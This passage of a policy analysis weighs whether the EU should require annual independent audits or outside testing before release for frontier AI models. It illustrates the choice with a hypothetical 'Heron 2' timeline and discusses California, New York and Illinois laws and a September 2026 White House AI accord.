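|---|---|---|
| January: monitoring fails | No outsider notices | No outsider notices |
| February: final preparations | No outside work | Evaluators find the weak filter |
| March: launch | Heron 2 goes on sale on the 1st with the weak filter | Heron 2 goes on sale on the 8th, after a repair and a retest |
| June: update | No outside check | No outside check, because Northlight has misjudged the change |
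| October | The auditor finds the January failure and questions the June decision | No outside work |

With only the annual audit, attackers who write in Estonian have seven months to exploit the weak filter before the auditor arrives in October. The auditor may still miss it, since auditors mostly examine procedures and records. With only the test before release, nobody outside Northlight learns about the monitoring failure, because the evaluators examine only the model. The June update also goes unchecked.

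If the EU can require only one of these, the test before release is the better choice for weapons and cyber offence, because an annual audit might come after an attack has already happened. The EU could make the test a condition of selling the model there. This would fit the Commission's position that it won't apply the Act to models still in testing, since the EU would not need authority over an unreleased model. For loss of control, the annual audit would be more useful, though a year is a long gap when companies replace their models every few months.

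### What the American rules add

American states have moved towards outside checks in steps. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but does not require them to use any. New York's RAISE Act will require safety frameworks and incident reports from January 2027. Illinois's SB 315, adopted in July 2026, goes furthest by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

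The Illinois law gives companies and auditors about a year and a half to prepare. This is a sensible precedent for the EU, because a duty that starts too soon would leave companies relying on inexperienced auditors. The law is much weaker evidence for testing before release, because it requires a yearly audit of the developer, not an outside test before each launch. No audits have taken place under the law, so there are no results from it to indicate whether compulsory audits make models safer.

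The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers the largest American developers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* explains that it calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by independent board members. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it carries no penalties and names no agency to supervise it, according to Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord*. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that it also prescribes no single testing method.

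After a later meeting between the companies and administration officials, the White House said the companies would hire an outside auditor by 31 December and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Some auditors may therefore start work before the company has settled the standards they are supposed to check.

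The accord could weaken the case for an EU mandate. If the leading companies hire outsiders anyway, a law would add less, and the same staff may have to respond to an Illinois auditor, an auditor under the accord and the evaluators required by the Code. But the accord leaves out Mistral and the Chinese developers, and American policy could change again. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, has called outside assessments "pseudoscience".

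The accord also makes two objections to an EU mandate harder to defend. Meta refused to sign the Code but has now promised in Washington to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, so it can hardly argue that outside scrutiny is unworkable. The American government would find it awkward to attack outside checks as a European burden on American companies now that its president has endorsed them.

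On balance, the American rules weaken the case for a separate EU audit of each company, because Illinois will require large developers to have an annual audit from 2028 anyway. The AI Office could accept the same report if it covered the right questions and the auditor was independent enough. But neither the state laws nor the accord requires an outsider to test a new flagship model before people in Europe can use it, which strengthens the case for an EU duty to test models before release.
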